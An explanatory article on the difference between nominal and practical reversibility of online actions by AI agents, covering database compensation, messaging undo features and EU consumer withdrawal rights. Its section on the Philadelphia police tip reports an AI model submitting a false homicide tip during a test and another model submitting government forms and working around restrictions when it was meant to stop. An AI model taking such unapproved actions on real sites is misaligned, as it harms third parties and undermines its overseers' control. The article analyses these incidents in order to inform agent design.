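# Nominal and practical reversibility of online actions

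## What makes an online action reversible

People usually call an online action reversible when the service offers a way to take it back, such as an undo link, a cancel button, a trash folder or a refund. This label matters more now that AI agents, programs that operate software and websites on a person's behalf, take such actions. Whether the service offers an undo is the obvious test for deciding which actions an agent may take alone and which need the user's consent first.

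Suppose the owner of a small repair shop asks an agent to email a supplier about a faulty compressor, order the replacement part, clear old files off the shop's shared drive, and post a notice that the shop will close on Friday. Every step can be undone in some way. If the owner stops the email within a few seconds, it is never sent. The owner may be able to cancel the order and get the money back minus a fee, but by then someone at the warehouse has already packed the part. The owner can restore the files from the trash folder, but a colleague may have already spent the morning rebuilding one of them. The owner can also delete the notice, but customers who read it may already have booked elsewhere.

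An action has *nominal reversibility* if an undo, cancellation or refund procedure exists for it. The whole errand is nominally reversible. An action meets the stricter standard of *practical reversibility* if using the procedure, in the time and with the attention available, would return everyone affected to roughly where they were. "Everyone" includes the warehouse worker and the customers, who never asked for an agent. Attention matters too, because an undo that lasts thirty seconds is little use to an owner who is lying under a car at the time. The *undo window* is the period in which someone can still use the undo. The *residue* is whatever remains after a successful undo, including fees, time spent, knowledge that others have gained, notifications, and the loss of later work that the undo wiped out.

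*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with little supervision, makes much the same distinction in engineering terms. It argues that designers should describe an undo by its consequences and not only by the command it runs. For example, reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a software release, and cancelling an agent's tool call does not remove data the call has already copied.

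The choice between the two standards determines where to put an *approval pause*, a point where the agent waits for the user to confirm an action. Under nominal reversibility, the agent could run the whole errand without pausing, while under practical reversibility it would probably have to pause before the notice, and perhaps before the order. Pausing at every step is not a safe default either, because people who get frequent requests tend to approve them without reading, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

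### Four ways an undo can work

Some undo features work by delaying the action. When Google (2009) launched Gmail's Undo Send, it explained that the feature "can't pull back an email that's already gone". Gmail instead held each message for five seconds, during which the user could stop it from being sent. Users can now choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Cancelling within that period leaves almost no lasting effects, because the message has not reached anyone. Once the period ends, the user can no longer cancel. The message is also sent by default. In the 2009 version, it went out even if the user closed Gmail or the browser crashed during the delay.

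*Restoration* puts back the exact earlier state from a saved copy or a version history. With a trash folder, "deleting" a file only moves it, and the owner can move it back until the folder empties. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of the actions that agents take through software tools, sets three conditions for an exact restoration. Some record must hold the prior state in full, whoever wants that state back must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may satisfy only the first condition. Any *disclosure*, meaning information that reaches someone who did not have it, permanently breaks the third, because restoring a file does not remove what a reader has learned from it. Restoration can also do damage. In the study's file tests, putting back the whole saved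 copy erased a later writer's edit every time there was one.

A refund, by contrast, is a *compensation*, a further action that offsets the first without erasing it. The buyer's balance returns to what it was, but the statement shows two entries and the seller has handled the order twice for nothing. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) call an agent's action compensable if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up leaves the world in a state acceptable under the user's revised instructions. Their examples are sending a correction after an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. This is a sensible test for an agent that serves one user, but it includes other people's losses only if the user's instructions mention them. Practical reversibility also depends on losses such as the seller's wasted packing, whether or not the user cares about them.

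In other cases, the person who wants to undo an action can only ask someone else to do it. A *chargeback*, for example, is a card payment reversed through the cardholder's bank after a dispute. Like a refund, it returns the buyer's money, but a third party reviews the evidence and decides, after a wait, whether to grant it. The buyer can't be sure of the result beforehand, as one usually can with a cancel button, because the decision may go against them.

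Several of these mechanisms can apply to the same action at different times. The shop owner may briefly be able to cancel the part before the seller starts processing the order, which is in effect a delay. After that, the owner can return the part for a refund or, if the seller refuses, dispute the charge with the bank. Undoing the same order becomes slower, more expensive and less certain at each stage, so whether it can be undone depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake.

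### Origins in databases and interface design

Database engineers had to sort out these cases decades before anyone worried about AI agents. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or leave no effect at all. A bank transfer needs this property, since a debit without the matching credit would lose money. But a system that promises to back out of a half-finished transaction must know which of its actions it can back out of, and Jim Gray, then at Tandem Computers, divided them into three categories:

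- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undo.
- Protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database, are ones that the system can and must undo if the transaction fails.
- Real actions cannot be undone once they have happened. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Systems reverse protected actions by using a log. Each change adds a record of the old and new values, and the system works backwards through these records to restore the starting state. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth and followed back out. Following the string did not reverse the Minotaur's death, because the Minotaur "was not a protected object".

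Since no log can reverse a real action, the system has to delay it. The system records the planned action and performs it only when the transaction commits, that is, when the outcome is final. Undo Send delays email in the same way, but with a timer instead of a commit. After the commit, Gray saw only one remedy, which was to run another transaction that corrects for the first. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone pays them the difference. Gray called these *compensating transactions* and counted legal redress among them. The practice is older than computers, and Gray pointed out that accountants never alter the books. They annotate the error and make a new compensating entry, so that the books remain a complete history.

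One example in the 1981 paper comes close to the repair shop's errand. A travel agent books flights, a car and hotel rooms for a customer, who then cancels the trip. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but each airline and hotel regards its own booking as complete. The agent cannot unilaterally abort any of the bookings, so he has to send each company a cancellation. Gray proposed that every such step should record, as it ran, the name and details of the step that would compensate for it, so that the list of things to undo would exist before anyone needed it. Where no automatic compensation would work, the recorded step might just send the message "Help, I can't handle this" to a person.

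Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, gave this approach a definite form. A *saga* is a long job that one can split into a sequence of smaller transactions, T1, T2, ..., Tn, while other people's transactions run in between. Each step Ti comes with a compensating transaction Ci. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole sequence runs,

T1, T2, ..., Tn

or the job breaks off after some step j and the compensations run in reverse order:

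T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

A compensating transaction undoes its step "from a semantic point of view", as Garcia-Molina and Salem put it, and need not return the database to its earlier state. They use airline reservations as an example. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, a saga adds one, and two other people then book, making 83. If the saga fails, the compensation must subtract one and leave 82. Resetting the count to 80 would restore the earlier state exactly but lose the other two bookings. Restoring a whole saved file can be a mistake for the same reason, because it can erase changes other people have made since the file was saved.

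Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledged that compensation has limits. A letter can be compensated for with a second letter explaining the problem, and a check with a stop-payment message to the bank, though they thought it better to avoid needing either. A transaction that fires a missile may have no compensation. The compensating step can also fail because of a bug or a missing file, leaving the system unable to finish the job or back out of it. They suggested keeping an alternative version of the step in reserve, or handing the problem to a programmer, which they called inelegant but practical.

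*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) examines how to undo a transaction when others have already relied on its result. One example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The purchase may have triggered an order to restock from the supplier and put the customer on the shop's mailing list. A refund or store credit settles the sale but changes neither of these. Someone has to decide separately whether to cancel the supplier's order and whether to keep the customer's address. Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing what happened with a hypothetical history in which the other transactions ran but the purchase did not. They guarantee only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that history would have produced. Much of what remains after an undo in later examples is similar, consisting of side effects that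 reached people who had no part in the undo.

The undo button has a different origin, although its mechanism is related. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray explained that a word processor can step backwards because it keeps a journal of every change and preserves the old values, much as a database does. Interface researchers were interested in how this helped the user. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Ben Shneiderman asked what made some programs a pleasure to use and named "rapid, reversible, incremental actions" among the central ideas. He observed that an UNDO command that returns the text to its previous state reduces anxiety about making mistakes or destroying a file. The idea became a design rule, "Permit easy reversal of actions". In *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (2016), Shneiderman argues that following the rule relieves anxiety and encourages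 people to explore unfamiliar options. Users may be able to reverse a single action or a whole group of them, such as the entry of a name and address.

This is good advice for a text editor, where the program holds everything the action affected. It works badly for a button that sends, buys or publishes, because users still feel confident that they can undo the action, but the program no longer has the saved state needed to do so. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, warns against "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". Its rollback screen previews which steps the system would restore or replay, marks effects it cannot automatically compensate for, and locks items that cannot be recovered.

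### What the judgement turns on

*POLAR* (2026) recounts that classical planning research in AI calls an action reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. Researchers have since published graded classes of reversibility. For an action on someone's real accounts, reversibility depends mostly on four facts.

Whether an online action can be reversed depends first on who must act, because an undo that the user or the agent can perform alone is far more dependable than one that needs a seller's agreement or a bank's ruling. It also depends on how long the undo window is compared with the time it takes anyone to notice the error. Once someone has seen the result or relied on it, restoring the record no longer restores the situation. Finally, the undo takes money and working time, some of which other people may have to provide.

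Zhai and colleagues argue that what it takes to undo a compensable action depends on the action, not on the agent's planning, since even the best planner cannot unsend an email after delivery. They also distinguish the agent's record of a task, which one can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which one often cannot. This seems right, but a better agent may still catch its own mistake sooner, which can determine whether it acts within a thirty-second window for undoing it.

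For the repair shop, the four facts come out roughly as follows.

| Step | Who must act | Undo window | Who may have seen it or relied on it | What the undo costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the supplier | The sender alone | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail | Nobody until it leaves | A click |
| Order for the part | The buyer asks and the seller agrees | Depends on the seller's terms | The seller and the carrier | Possibly a fee and postage, plus a later repair |
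| Clearing old files | Anyone with access to the trash folder | Until the folder empties | Colleagues who went looking for a file | Time to find and check the files |
| Public notice | Whoever posted it | Usually as long as the notice is up | Every reader | A correction, which some readers will miss |

The notice is easy to undo and probably has the longest undo window of the four steps, but the owner has the least hope of actually taking it back. The email has the shortest window, though an undo within that window is the cleanest of the four.

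## Messages and posts: what unsending and deleting leave behind

The repair shop's email and public notice illustrate a pattern that holds for most messaging services. Senders have only seconds to stop a message from arriving. Undo options that last for days or months remove the message from places it has already reached, and how much that helps depends on who has read, copied or forwarded it in the meantime.

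### Stopping a message before it leaves

Gmail's Undo Send is the strongest of these tools, because a message stopped in time produces no notification, preview or copy. Microsoft's free email service, Outlook.com, has a similar feature, but the user has to turn it on and can choose only 5 or 10 seconds. Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message* explains that the feature works by delaying the message, and that once the delay ends, the message is "gone from your email server and out of your control".

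Slack, a workplace chat service, has an "unsend" command that feels much the same to use but does something weaker. According to Slack's *Edit or delete messages*, pressing a keyboard shortcut within 15 seconds of sending removes the message from the channel and returns its text and files to the message box for editing. The message has already appeared in the channel by then, so a colleague may have read it. The command works only on a desktop computer, only while the sender stays in the conversation, and only if the message box is empty, so a sender who has started typing another message has to clear it first.

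### Recalling email after delivery

When a sender with a work or school account recalls a delivered message in Outlook, Microsoft's servers try to delete it from each recipient's mailbox. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the servers keep trying for up to 24 hours, and the sender gets a link to a report with the result for each recipient. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) gives a default limit of 365 days for recalling a message, which an administrator can change to anything from five minutes to ten years.

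The main restriction on recall is who the recipient is. For years it worked only when both people had accounts in the same organization. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that an organization could let chosen outside organizations recall messages from its mailboxes, with the rollout due to finish by early September. The feature is off by default, and the receiving organization has to add the sender's organization to a trusted list. Office365ITPros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that people who send something confidential to a Gmail or Proton address still "can do nothing about it". The shop owner's email to the supplier would almost certainly not qualify, because a small repair shop is unlikely to be on a supplier's trusted list.

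Recalling a message within one organization usually deletes it. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports an average success rate of over 90% for the current version of the recall feature, compared with 40% for its predecessor, based on several months of use by Microsoft's own employees. These rates are an imperfect measure of practical reversibility. The older version could delete only unread messages, so a successful recall was fairly good evidence that the recipient had not read the message. The current version also deletes messages that people have read, which Microsoft gives as one reason for the higher rate. Some of the improvement therefore comes from recalls that happened too late to prevent disclosure, though Microsoft does not say how much.

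Microsoft's instructions are also inconsistent about whether Outlook can recall a message that has been read. The support page for ordinary users still describes recall as retrieving messages that recipients have not opened. According to the technical documentation, the same statement in Outlook's recall window is no longer accurate, and recall covers read messages unless an administrator has turned this off.

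A successful recall doesn't remove copies that the recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, although Microsoft's servers can recall copies that a mailbox forwarded automatically within the organization. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, which preserves messages for possible use in a legal case, the recalled message still turns up when the organization searches its records.

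Microsoft's message recall originally gave recipients no notice, and the company reported in 2024 that people were puzzled when messages they had read vanished. Administrators can now have the system notify recipients of every recall or only of recalls of messages they had read. The second option makes more sense for a sender who hopes for a clean undo, because it explains to recipients why a message they read is missing without alerting them to unread messages they would otherwise never have known about.

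### Deleting chat messages for everyone

WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and Slack all let people delete a message from other people's view of a conversation. WhatsApp's time limit for doing this was seven minutes when the feature launched (MacRumors, 2017). By 2022 it was a little over an hour, and WhatsApp then extended it to two days and 12 hours, according to Tom's Guide's *WhatsApp now lets you delete messages two days after sending them* (2022). A longer limit gives the sender more time to notice a mistake, but it also gives recipients more time to read the message before it is deleted.

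In its support article at launch, quoted by MacRumors, WhatsApp warned that recipients might see a message before it was deleted or if the deletion failed. The sender isn't told of a failure, a disadvantage compared with Outlook's report, because they may believe the message is gone when it is still on the other person's phone. When the deletion works, the recipient sees the line "This message was deleted", as the consumer organization Which? notes.

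Copies of a deleted message can survive outside the chat. *WhatsApp "Delete for Everyone" feature potentially puts user privacy at risk* (Truță, 2019), an article that the security company Bitdefender updated in July 2026, lists notification previews, screenshots, downloaded media and chat backups. Some phones also keep a notification history, which may include the deleted text. What survives can depend on the recipient's phone and settings, which the sender may not know. In 2019 The Next Web reported that deleting a photo from a WhatsApp group also removed it from the photo gallery on Android phones, but not on iPhones set to save WhatsApp pictures automatically.

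iMessage gives the sender two minutes. Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone* explains that the message disappears and a note, "You unsent a message", takes its place. The note appears in both people's conversations, according to Apple World Today. Unsending works fully only if everyone has iOS 16 or the equivalent Mac or iPad software. On an older device the original may stay where it was, though in that case the sender at least gets a warning that the recipient may still see it.

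Editing a message has a similar problem. Apple's *How to edit messages on your iPhone* states that users can edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes of sending it, and that the result is marked "Edited". If the recipient has older software, the correction arrives as a second message that begins with "Edited to", so they have both the mistake and the correction. This may be fine for correcting a meeting time, but it doesn't help someone who wants to withdraw an insult.

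Slack members can unsend a message only within 15 seconds, but they can delete their own messages after that unless the workspace's owners restrict deletion. Ordinary users cannot reverse a deletion, so an agent that deletes the wrong message while trying to correct a mistake makes a second one that it cannot undo. Copies of a deleted message may still remain. Under one of Slack's retention settings, the service keeps all messages and a record of edits and deletions. Salesforce, which owns Slack, adds that if an organization copies its messages to an outside archive for legal searches, deleting them in Slack does not remove them from the archive.

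Replies also remain after a message is deleted. According to Zapier, a software company, if colleagues have replied to a message in a thread, "This message was deleted" stays at the top after the sender deletes it. In Zapier's illustration, the reply underneath reads "I can't believe you said that in a public channel". Anyone who opens the thread can no longer read the original message, but can see that it offended someone and who that was. The deletion notice can also make people curious about a message they might otherwise have scrolled past.

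### Notifications and what they carry

A notification matters most when it contains the message. A phone alert with only the words "new message" briefly distracts the recipient, but one that shows the first two lines may disclose everything the sender wanted to withdraw. An email notification containing a chat message puts a copy in a different system, and deleting the message from the chat service may not delete that copy.

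A service can remove some of what a deleted message leaves behind. In Zulip, a chat program for teams, deleting a message cancels any email notifications still waiting to go out and removes the alerts from phones and desktops, according to Zulip's *Delete a message*. This leaves considerably less behind if the sender deletes the message quickly, but it does not recall emails already sent, and people may have already read the alerts. Zulip also archives deleted messages for 30 days by default, which lets a server administrator restore messages deleted by accident but keeps the deleted text on the server for longer.

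Zulip's *Edit or delete a message* advises that anyone who has posted a password by mistake may want to change it, whether or not they also delete the message, because people could have copied it or received it in a notification. Changing the password does not reverse the disclosure, but it makes the disclosed information useless. The same remedy works for access codes and meeting links, but not for a diagnosis, a salary or an opinion about a colleague, which stay just as informative after deletion. An agent about to send something can therefore judge the risk better by whether the sender could later make the information worthless than by whether the service has a delete button.

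Cancelling a calendar invitation does not undo all its effects, even when the invitation disclosed nothing sensitive. If an agent invites twelve people to a meeting at the wrong time, cancelling it corrects their calendars but usually interrupts each of them with a second notification. Anyone who moved another appointment to make room also has to move it back. Cancelling without a notification would avoid the second interruption, but someone might still turn up.

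Reverting an edit to a shared document usually leaves both the edit and the reversal in the version history, where collaborators with access can still read the removed text. If the agent mentioned a colleague in a comment, the colleague may also have an email about it. The history is helpful if the agent entered a wrong figure in a budget, because it shows what happened, but a confidential figure pasted into the wrong document has to be removed from the history as well.

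### Public posts

The sender of a private message knows who received it and can write to them again, but someone who posts publicly usually cannot find out who read the post. Zapier makes the same point about Slack channels, where people may have seen a message before it was deleted and the sender will never know who. Screenshots and quotations can also spread a public post to people who never visited the original page, and whoever made them has no reason to check whether the poster has since changed their mind.

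Deletion can even make a mistake harder to correct. Suppose the shop's notice was wrong and the shop will be open on Friday after all. If the owner deletes the notice, new visitors no longer see the mistake, but customers who read it on Tuesday still believe the shop will be closed. Editing the notice to say the shop will be open works better, because some of those customers may see the correction when they check back.

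If a post contains someone's home address, the author should delete it at once, because each new reader adds to the harm. If a post makes a false accusation, the author should delete it to keep new readers from seeing it and publish a correction to tell earlier readers it was false. An agent that only deletes the post leaves those earlier readers uninformed. Even an equally public correction won't reach exactly the same people, so the remaining harm depends on how many readers saw the original and acted on it, which the author may never find out.

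### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident in 2026 shows that the outcome of a mistake may have little to do with whether it can be undone. On July 18, during a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects information about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. The model filled out the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

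Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then, the tip had already been marked as spam, which kept it from reaching investigators. The notification let the police look up the record and confirm that nobody was working on a false lead. Doing so took some of their time, and the incident also led them to issue a public statement reminding technology companies that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

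If the tip had reached a detective, the same notification would have repaired much less. It could have stopped further work on the lead, but not returned the hours already spent on it. If the detective had called the victim's family about new information, a second call explaining that the information came from a software test would have been only nominal compensation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and reports that the cases identified had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the Philadelphia tip's result, but the result is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do unasked, because it depended on how the police site handled spam, which neither the model nor Anthropic controlled. Before the submission,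 the only safe assumption was that a person would read the tip and take it seriously, as the site invites them to do. An agent should therefore not submit such a form without approval, even if its operator could later write to the police and withdraw the tip.

A rule that requires approval has to hold even when the agent is inclined to continue. If the agent is responsible for stopping at the last step, the rule is only as reliable as the agent. Fortune reports a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic describes most of the behavior in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

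### A short window with nobody watching

The police tip went unreported for 81 days. Even a much more attentive owner would miss most chances to unsend a message. Suppose the shop owner checks on the agent once an hour, and the agent sends messages at times unrelated to these checks. If the undo window lasts *w* minutes, where *w* is less than 60, the chance that the next check falls inside it is *w*/60. Gmail's longest window is 30 seconds, so the chance is 0.5/60, or 1 in 120. Checking every five minutes would raise it to 1 in 10, but the owner would still have to recognize the mistake and click Undo immediately. Checking that often would also use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

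| Undo | Longest window | Where the message is by then | Chance that an hourly check falls inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack unsend | 15 seconds | In the channel | 0.4% |
| Gmail Undo Send | 30 seconds | Not yet sent | 0.8% |
| iMessage unsend | 2 minutes | On the recipient's device | 3.3% |
| WhatsApp delete for everyone | 2 days and 12 hours | On the recipient's device | 100% |
| Outlook recall | 365 days by default | In the mailbox, perhaps read or forwarded | 100% |

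An owner who checks hourly can be sure of being in time to use only WhatsApp's deletion and Outlook's recall, and recipients may already have read the messages these remove. Gmail's undo would prevent disclosure, but the owner will rarely be there in time to use it. All five features make an unwatched agent's messages nominally reversible, but none gives them much practical reversibility.

Unlike the owner, the agent is always present when it sends something, so it could use the short undo window itself if it had access to the undo command. An agent that operates Gmail in a browser can click the undo link, but one that sends mail through another program may not have that link. The agent also has to stay where it is, because if it posts in Slack and moves on to its next task, it loses the unsend command when it leaves the conversation.

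More importantly, the agent has to recognize the mistake. Rereading a message just after sending it may reveal a wrong address that the mail program filled in automatically, a missing attachment or placeholder text. It is much less likely to reveal that the agent misunderstood what the owner wanted, since the agent will probably reread the message with the same misunderstanding. The agent could also have checked nearly all the same things before clicking Send, without a time limit. An agent that can catch the error should therefore check the draft.

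The window is more useful when new information arrives after the click, such as when the owner writes "wait, wrong supplier" or a separate program finds that the email conflicts with the owner's instructions. A program can respond within seconds, but a person usually can't unless someone has set a much longer sending delay. For the shop's email, choosing 30 seconds instead of 5 adds little delay and may catch the occasional wrong address. But when deciding whether the agent may write to the supplier without asking, the owner should assume that the supplier will read whatever the agent sends.

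## Orders: cancellation periods and legal rights of withdrawal

Buyers usually have more time to change their minds than people who send messages. Gmail gives a sender at most 30 seconds to undo a send, while European consumer law gives a buyer 14 days to withdraw, counted from delivery in the case of goods. Someone who reviews an agent's purchases weekly would still be in time to cancel most of them. The effect of cancelling depends on how far the order has progressed.

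Until the seller dispatches the goods, the buyer can often just cancel. Once the parcel is on its way, the seller may be unable to stop it, so a buyer who has already noticed a mistake still has to wait for the parcel and send it back. After delivery, the buyer can return the goods, usually at some cost, and the seller may deduct something for wear if the buyer has used them. With a service such as a translation, there may be nothing to return once the provider has finished the job. Some bookings, such as a non-refundable hotel night, are final for the guest as soon as the agent makes them, even if the stay is months away.

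A legal right to cancel doesn't save the parcel a journey or make worn shoes new. It mainly settles which side pays.

### The EU right of withdrawal

A *right of withdrawal* is a statutory right to cancel a distance purchase within a set period without giving a reason. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) grants this right to consumers who buy from a trader online, by telephone or by mail.

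The right of withdrawal applies only when a consumer buys from a trader, which excludes some purchases an agent might make. A consumer is a person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. The owner of the repair shop is therefore not a consumer when buying a compressor part for the shop, and can cancel only if the supplier's terms allow it. If the owner uses the same agent to buy running shoes for themselves, they have 14 days to change their mind. An online marketplace must tell buyers whether a third-party seller has declared itself a trader and, if it hasn't, that EU consumer rights do not apply to the sale. An agent that picks the slightly cheaper of two identical listings may lose the right of withdrawal if that seller is not a trader.

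For goods, the 14 days run from the day the buyer, or someone the buyer has named, receives them. If the items in one order arrive separately, the period starts when the last one arrives. For regular deliveries, it starts when the first one arrives. For services, and for digital content such as downloads, it starts on the day of the contract.

These starting dates matter most when nobody has looked closely at the purchase beforehand. A buyer usually discovers a wrong size on opening the box, when the period has just begun. But if an agent signs its user up for home broadband and the provider connects the line three weeks later, the 14 days end before the user can find out that the connection is too slow. Similarly, a buyer who ignores the first pair in a monthly sock subscription has lost the right to withdraw by the time the second arrives.

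If the seller does not tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period lasts 12 months longer than the original 14 days. If the seller provides this information within a year, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it to withdraw.

To withdraw, the buyer has to send the seller a clear statement before the period ends, though it can arrive later. The European Union directive includes a standard form, but the buyer doesn't have to use it. Mailing the goods back without a note is risky, because the buyer has to prove that they withdrew. After sending the statement, the buyer has 14 days to return the goods. The seller has 14 days to refund the money, but may wait until it has the goods or proof that the buyer has sent them. A buyer who uses each deadline in full could be without the money for a month after delivery. Withdrawing also automatically ends any add-on contract that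 depends on the purchase, such as a service plan for a phone.

### What the refund leaves out

The seller has to refund the price and the cost of delivery. The delivery refund is capped at the cost of the seller's cheapest standard option, so a buyer who chose something faster pays the difference. The buyer also pays the return postage, unless the seller agreed to pay it or didn't say beforehand that the buyer would have to. Buyers are liable for any loss in value caused by handling the goods more than is needed to find out what they are like and whether they work, and this can be deducted from the refund. A buyer who commuted in a pair of shoes for a week would seem to be liable, but not one who only tried them on at home.

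For goods, then, the buyer's loss in money is:

(delivery paid − cheapest standard delivery) + return postage + loss in value from use

Suppose an agent orders shoes for €120 and chooses express delivery for €15, although standard delivery costs €5. The buyer pays €135. The shoes do not fit, the buyer withdraws in time, and the return postage is €8. The seller refunds €120 plus €5, so the buyer gets €125 back. The buyer is €10 short on the original payment and has spent another €8, which leaves them €18 down:

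(15 − 5) + 8 + 0 = 18

This loss is 15% of the price of the shoes, even though the buyer fully and lawfully cancelled the order. More than half of it comes from choosing express delivery. With standard delivery, the same mistake would have cost €8, so an agent with no instructions about speed can make an order more reversible by choosing the cheapest delivery option. If the buyer had worn the shoes outdoors and reduced their value by €30, the loss would have been €48.

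The seller also loses out, because it refunds €5 that it has probably already paid to the carrier and has to inspect and restock the shoes. If the delivery charges match what the carriers were paid, the two journeys cost €23, of which the buyer pays €18 and the seller €5. The seller still has the buyer's name, address and shoe size, and the directive leaves the handling of that information to data protection law.

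A buyer cannot return the part of a service they have already received. If they asked for the service to begin during the 14-day withdrawal period and then withdraw, they pay for that part in proportion to the total price. Someone who withdraws after 10 days of a 30-day service costing €60 owes €20. The buyer owes nothing if they never expressly asked for an early start, or if the seller failed to explain the right of withdrawal or the charge. An agent that routinely ticks a box asking for services to start at once can therefore leave the buyer owing money, €2 a day in this example, when withdrawal would otherwise have been free.

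### Purchases that the right does not cover

Article 16 of the European Union directive lists the purchases that carry no right of withdrawal. They include:

- goods made to the buyer's specifications or clearly personalized, and goods that spoil quickly
- sealed goods that the buyer has opened, if health or hygiene makes them unsuitable for return, as well as opened recordings and software
- hotel rooms and other short-term accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure services for a specific date or period
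- services that the trader has fully performed, and digital content that the trader has begun to supply, provided the buyer agreed to this and accepted the loss of the right
- purchases whose price depends on financial markets, and purchases at a public auction.

Most of these exceptions protect sellers from being left with something they could not resell, such as a ring engraved with the buyer's initials. The directive also excludes passenger transport almost entirely, so it gives travelers no 14-day right to cancel a train or plane ticket.

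A non-refundable hotel night can also cost €120, like the shoes, and the booking site may well have a button that cancels it. But because the room is for a specific date, the guest has no right of withdrawal and depends on the hotel's terms, which in this case give no refund. The guest loses €120, while the buyer of the shoes loses €18. A rule that let an agent order anything with a cancel button would treat the two purchases alike.

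The hotel keeps the guest's €120 and can sell the room again if the guest cancels early enough, so cancelling may benefit the hotel more than the guest. An agent that has booked the wrong night should still cancel promptly, even though its user gets no refund, unless the hotel would agree to change the date.

When buying digital content, the agent itself can end the right of withdrawal. Suppose it buys a €40 e-book and ticks a box agreeing to immediate supply and accepting that this ends the right. Once the download has begun and the seller has confirmed the agreement, the buyer no longer has 14 days to withdraw. Keeping the right usually means waiting for the book, because few sellers would supply one that the buyer could read and then return for a full refund.

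The directive requires sellers to tell buyers, before they order, if they will have no right of withdrawal or how they could lose it. A careful agent can read this notice at the checkout and stop before placing the order. The notice is far better evidence of what the buyer could get back than a cancel button is, though it does not help with sellers who leave it out.

### The online withdrawal function

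Buyers who have a right of withdrawal may still struggle to find out how to use it. The law firm K&L Gates, in *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), describes a right that was often "buried behind opaque forms and inconsistent processes". A later directive, 2023/2673, aims to let consumers withdraw from a contract as easily as they can conclude it (Council of the European Union, 2023). It applies from 19 June 2026, according to the European Commission.

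Anyone who sells to consumers through a website or app must now provide a withdrawal function if the purchase carries a right of withdrawal. The seller must label the function with words such as "withdraw from contract here" and keep it prominent and available for the whole withdrawal period. The buyer gives or confirms their name, the details identifying the contract and a way to receive confirmation, then presses a second button labeled "confirm withdrawal" or something equally clear. The seller must then send an acknowledgement that records the content, date and time of the withdrawal statement, which should make it much easier for the buyer to prove that they withdrew.

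The second button adds an approval pause before the withdrawal. According to the Council of the European Union text, this prevents consumers from withdrawing by accident. The precaution is sensible because a withdrawal can also be hard to reverse. A buyer who cancels the wrong order may find that the goods have sold out or the price has gone up. An agent allowed to cancel purchases needs to be as careful about which order it cancels as about what it buys.

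EU directives take effect through national laws. Before the June date, the legal news site Lexgo reported in *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* that Belgium had not yet passed its law. In July, K&L Gates described the requirement as in effect through local laws in all member states. A buyer who cannot find the button can still withdraw by email or with the standard form, because the new function adds to those methods.

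### The UK and the United States

The UK implemented the 2011 directive through *The Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013*. Consumers have the same basic 14-day period. They also lose the right once the trader has supplied a service or digital content during that period, if they acknowledged beforehand that they would lose it. Add-on contracts end automatically with the main one. However, the UK has left the EU, and its official copy of the directive's article on the *Right of withdrawal* has not been updated with any amendments since the end of 2020. The new withdrawal function is therefore not part of the UK rules, but UK businesses must provide it if they target customers in the EU, according to *The EU's new withdrawal button* by the law firm Edwin Coe.

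The Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives buyers until midnight of the third business day to cancel some purchases by mailing a form or letter. The FTC's *Buyer's Remorse* explains that the rule applies to certain sales at the buyer's home, workplace or dormitory, or at a temporary location such as a hotel room or fairground, but not to sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone. The rule also excludes most purchases that are not mainly for personal, family or household use, so it would not help the repair shop either. An American who buys shoes on a website generally depends on the store's own return policy.

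Air tickets are an exception. eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires airlines to let customers either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying or cancel it without penalty. Each airline chooses which option to offer, and the option must last at least 24 hours if the customer books a week or more before departure. A hold is easier to undo because the customer hasn't paid and can let the reservation lapse. If the customer has paid by credit card and cancels, the airline has seven business days to refund the payment, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*.

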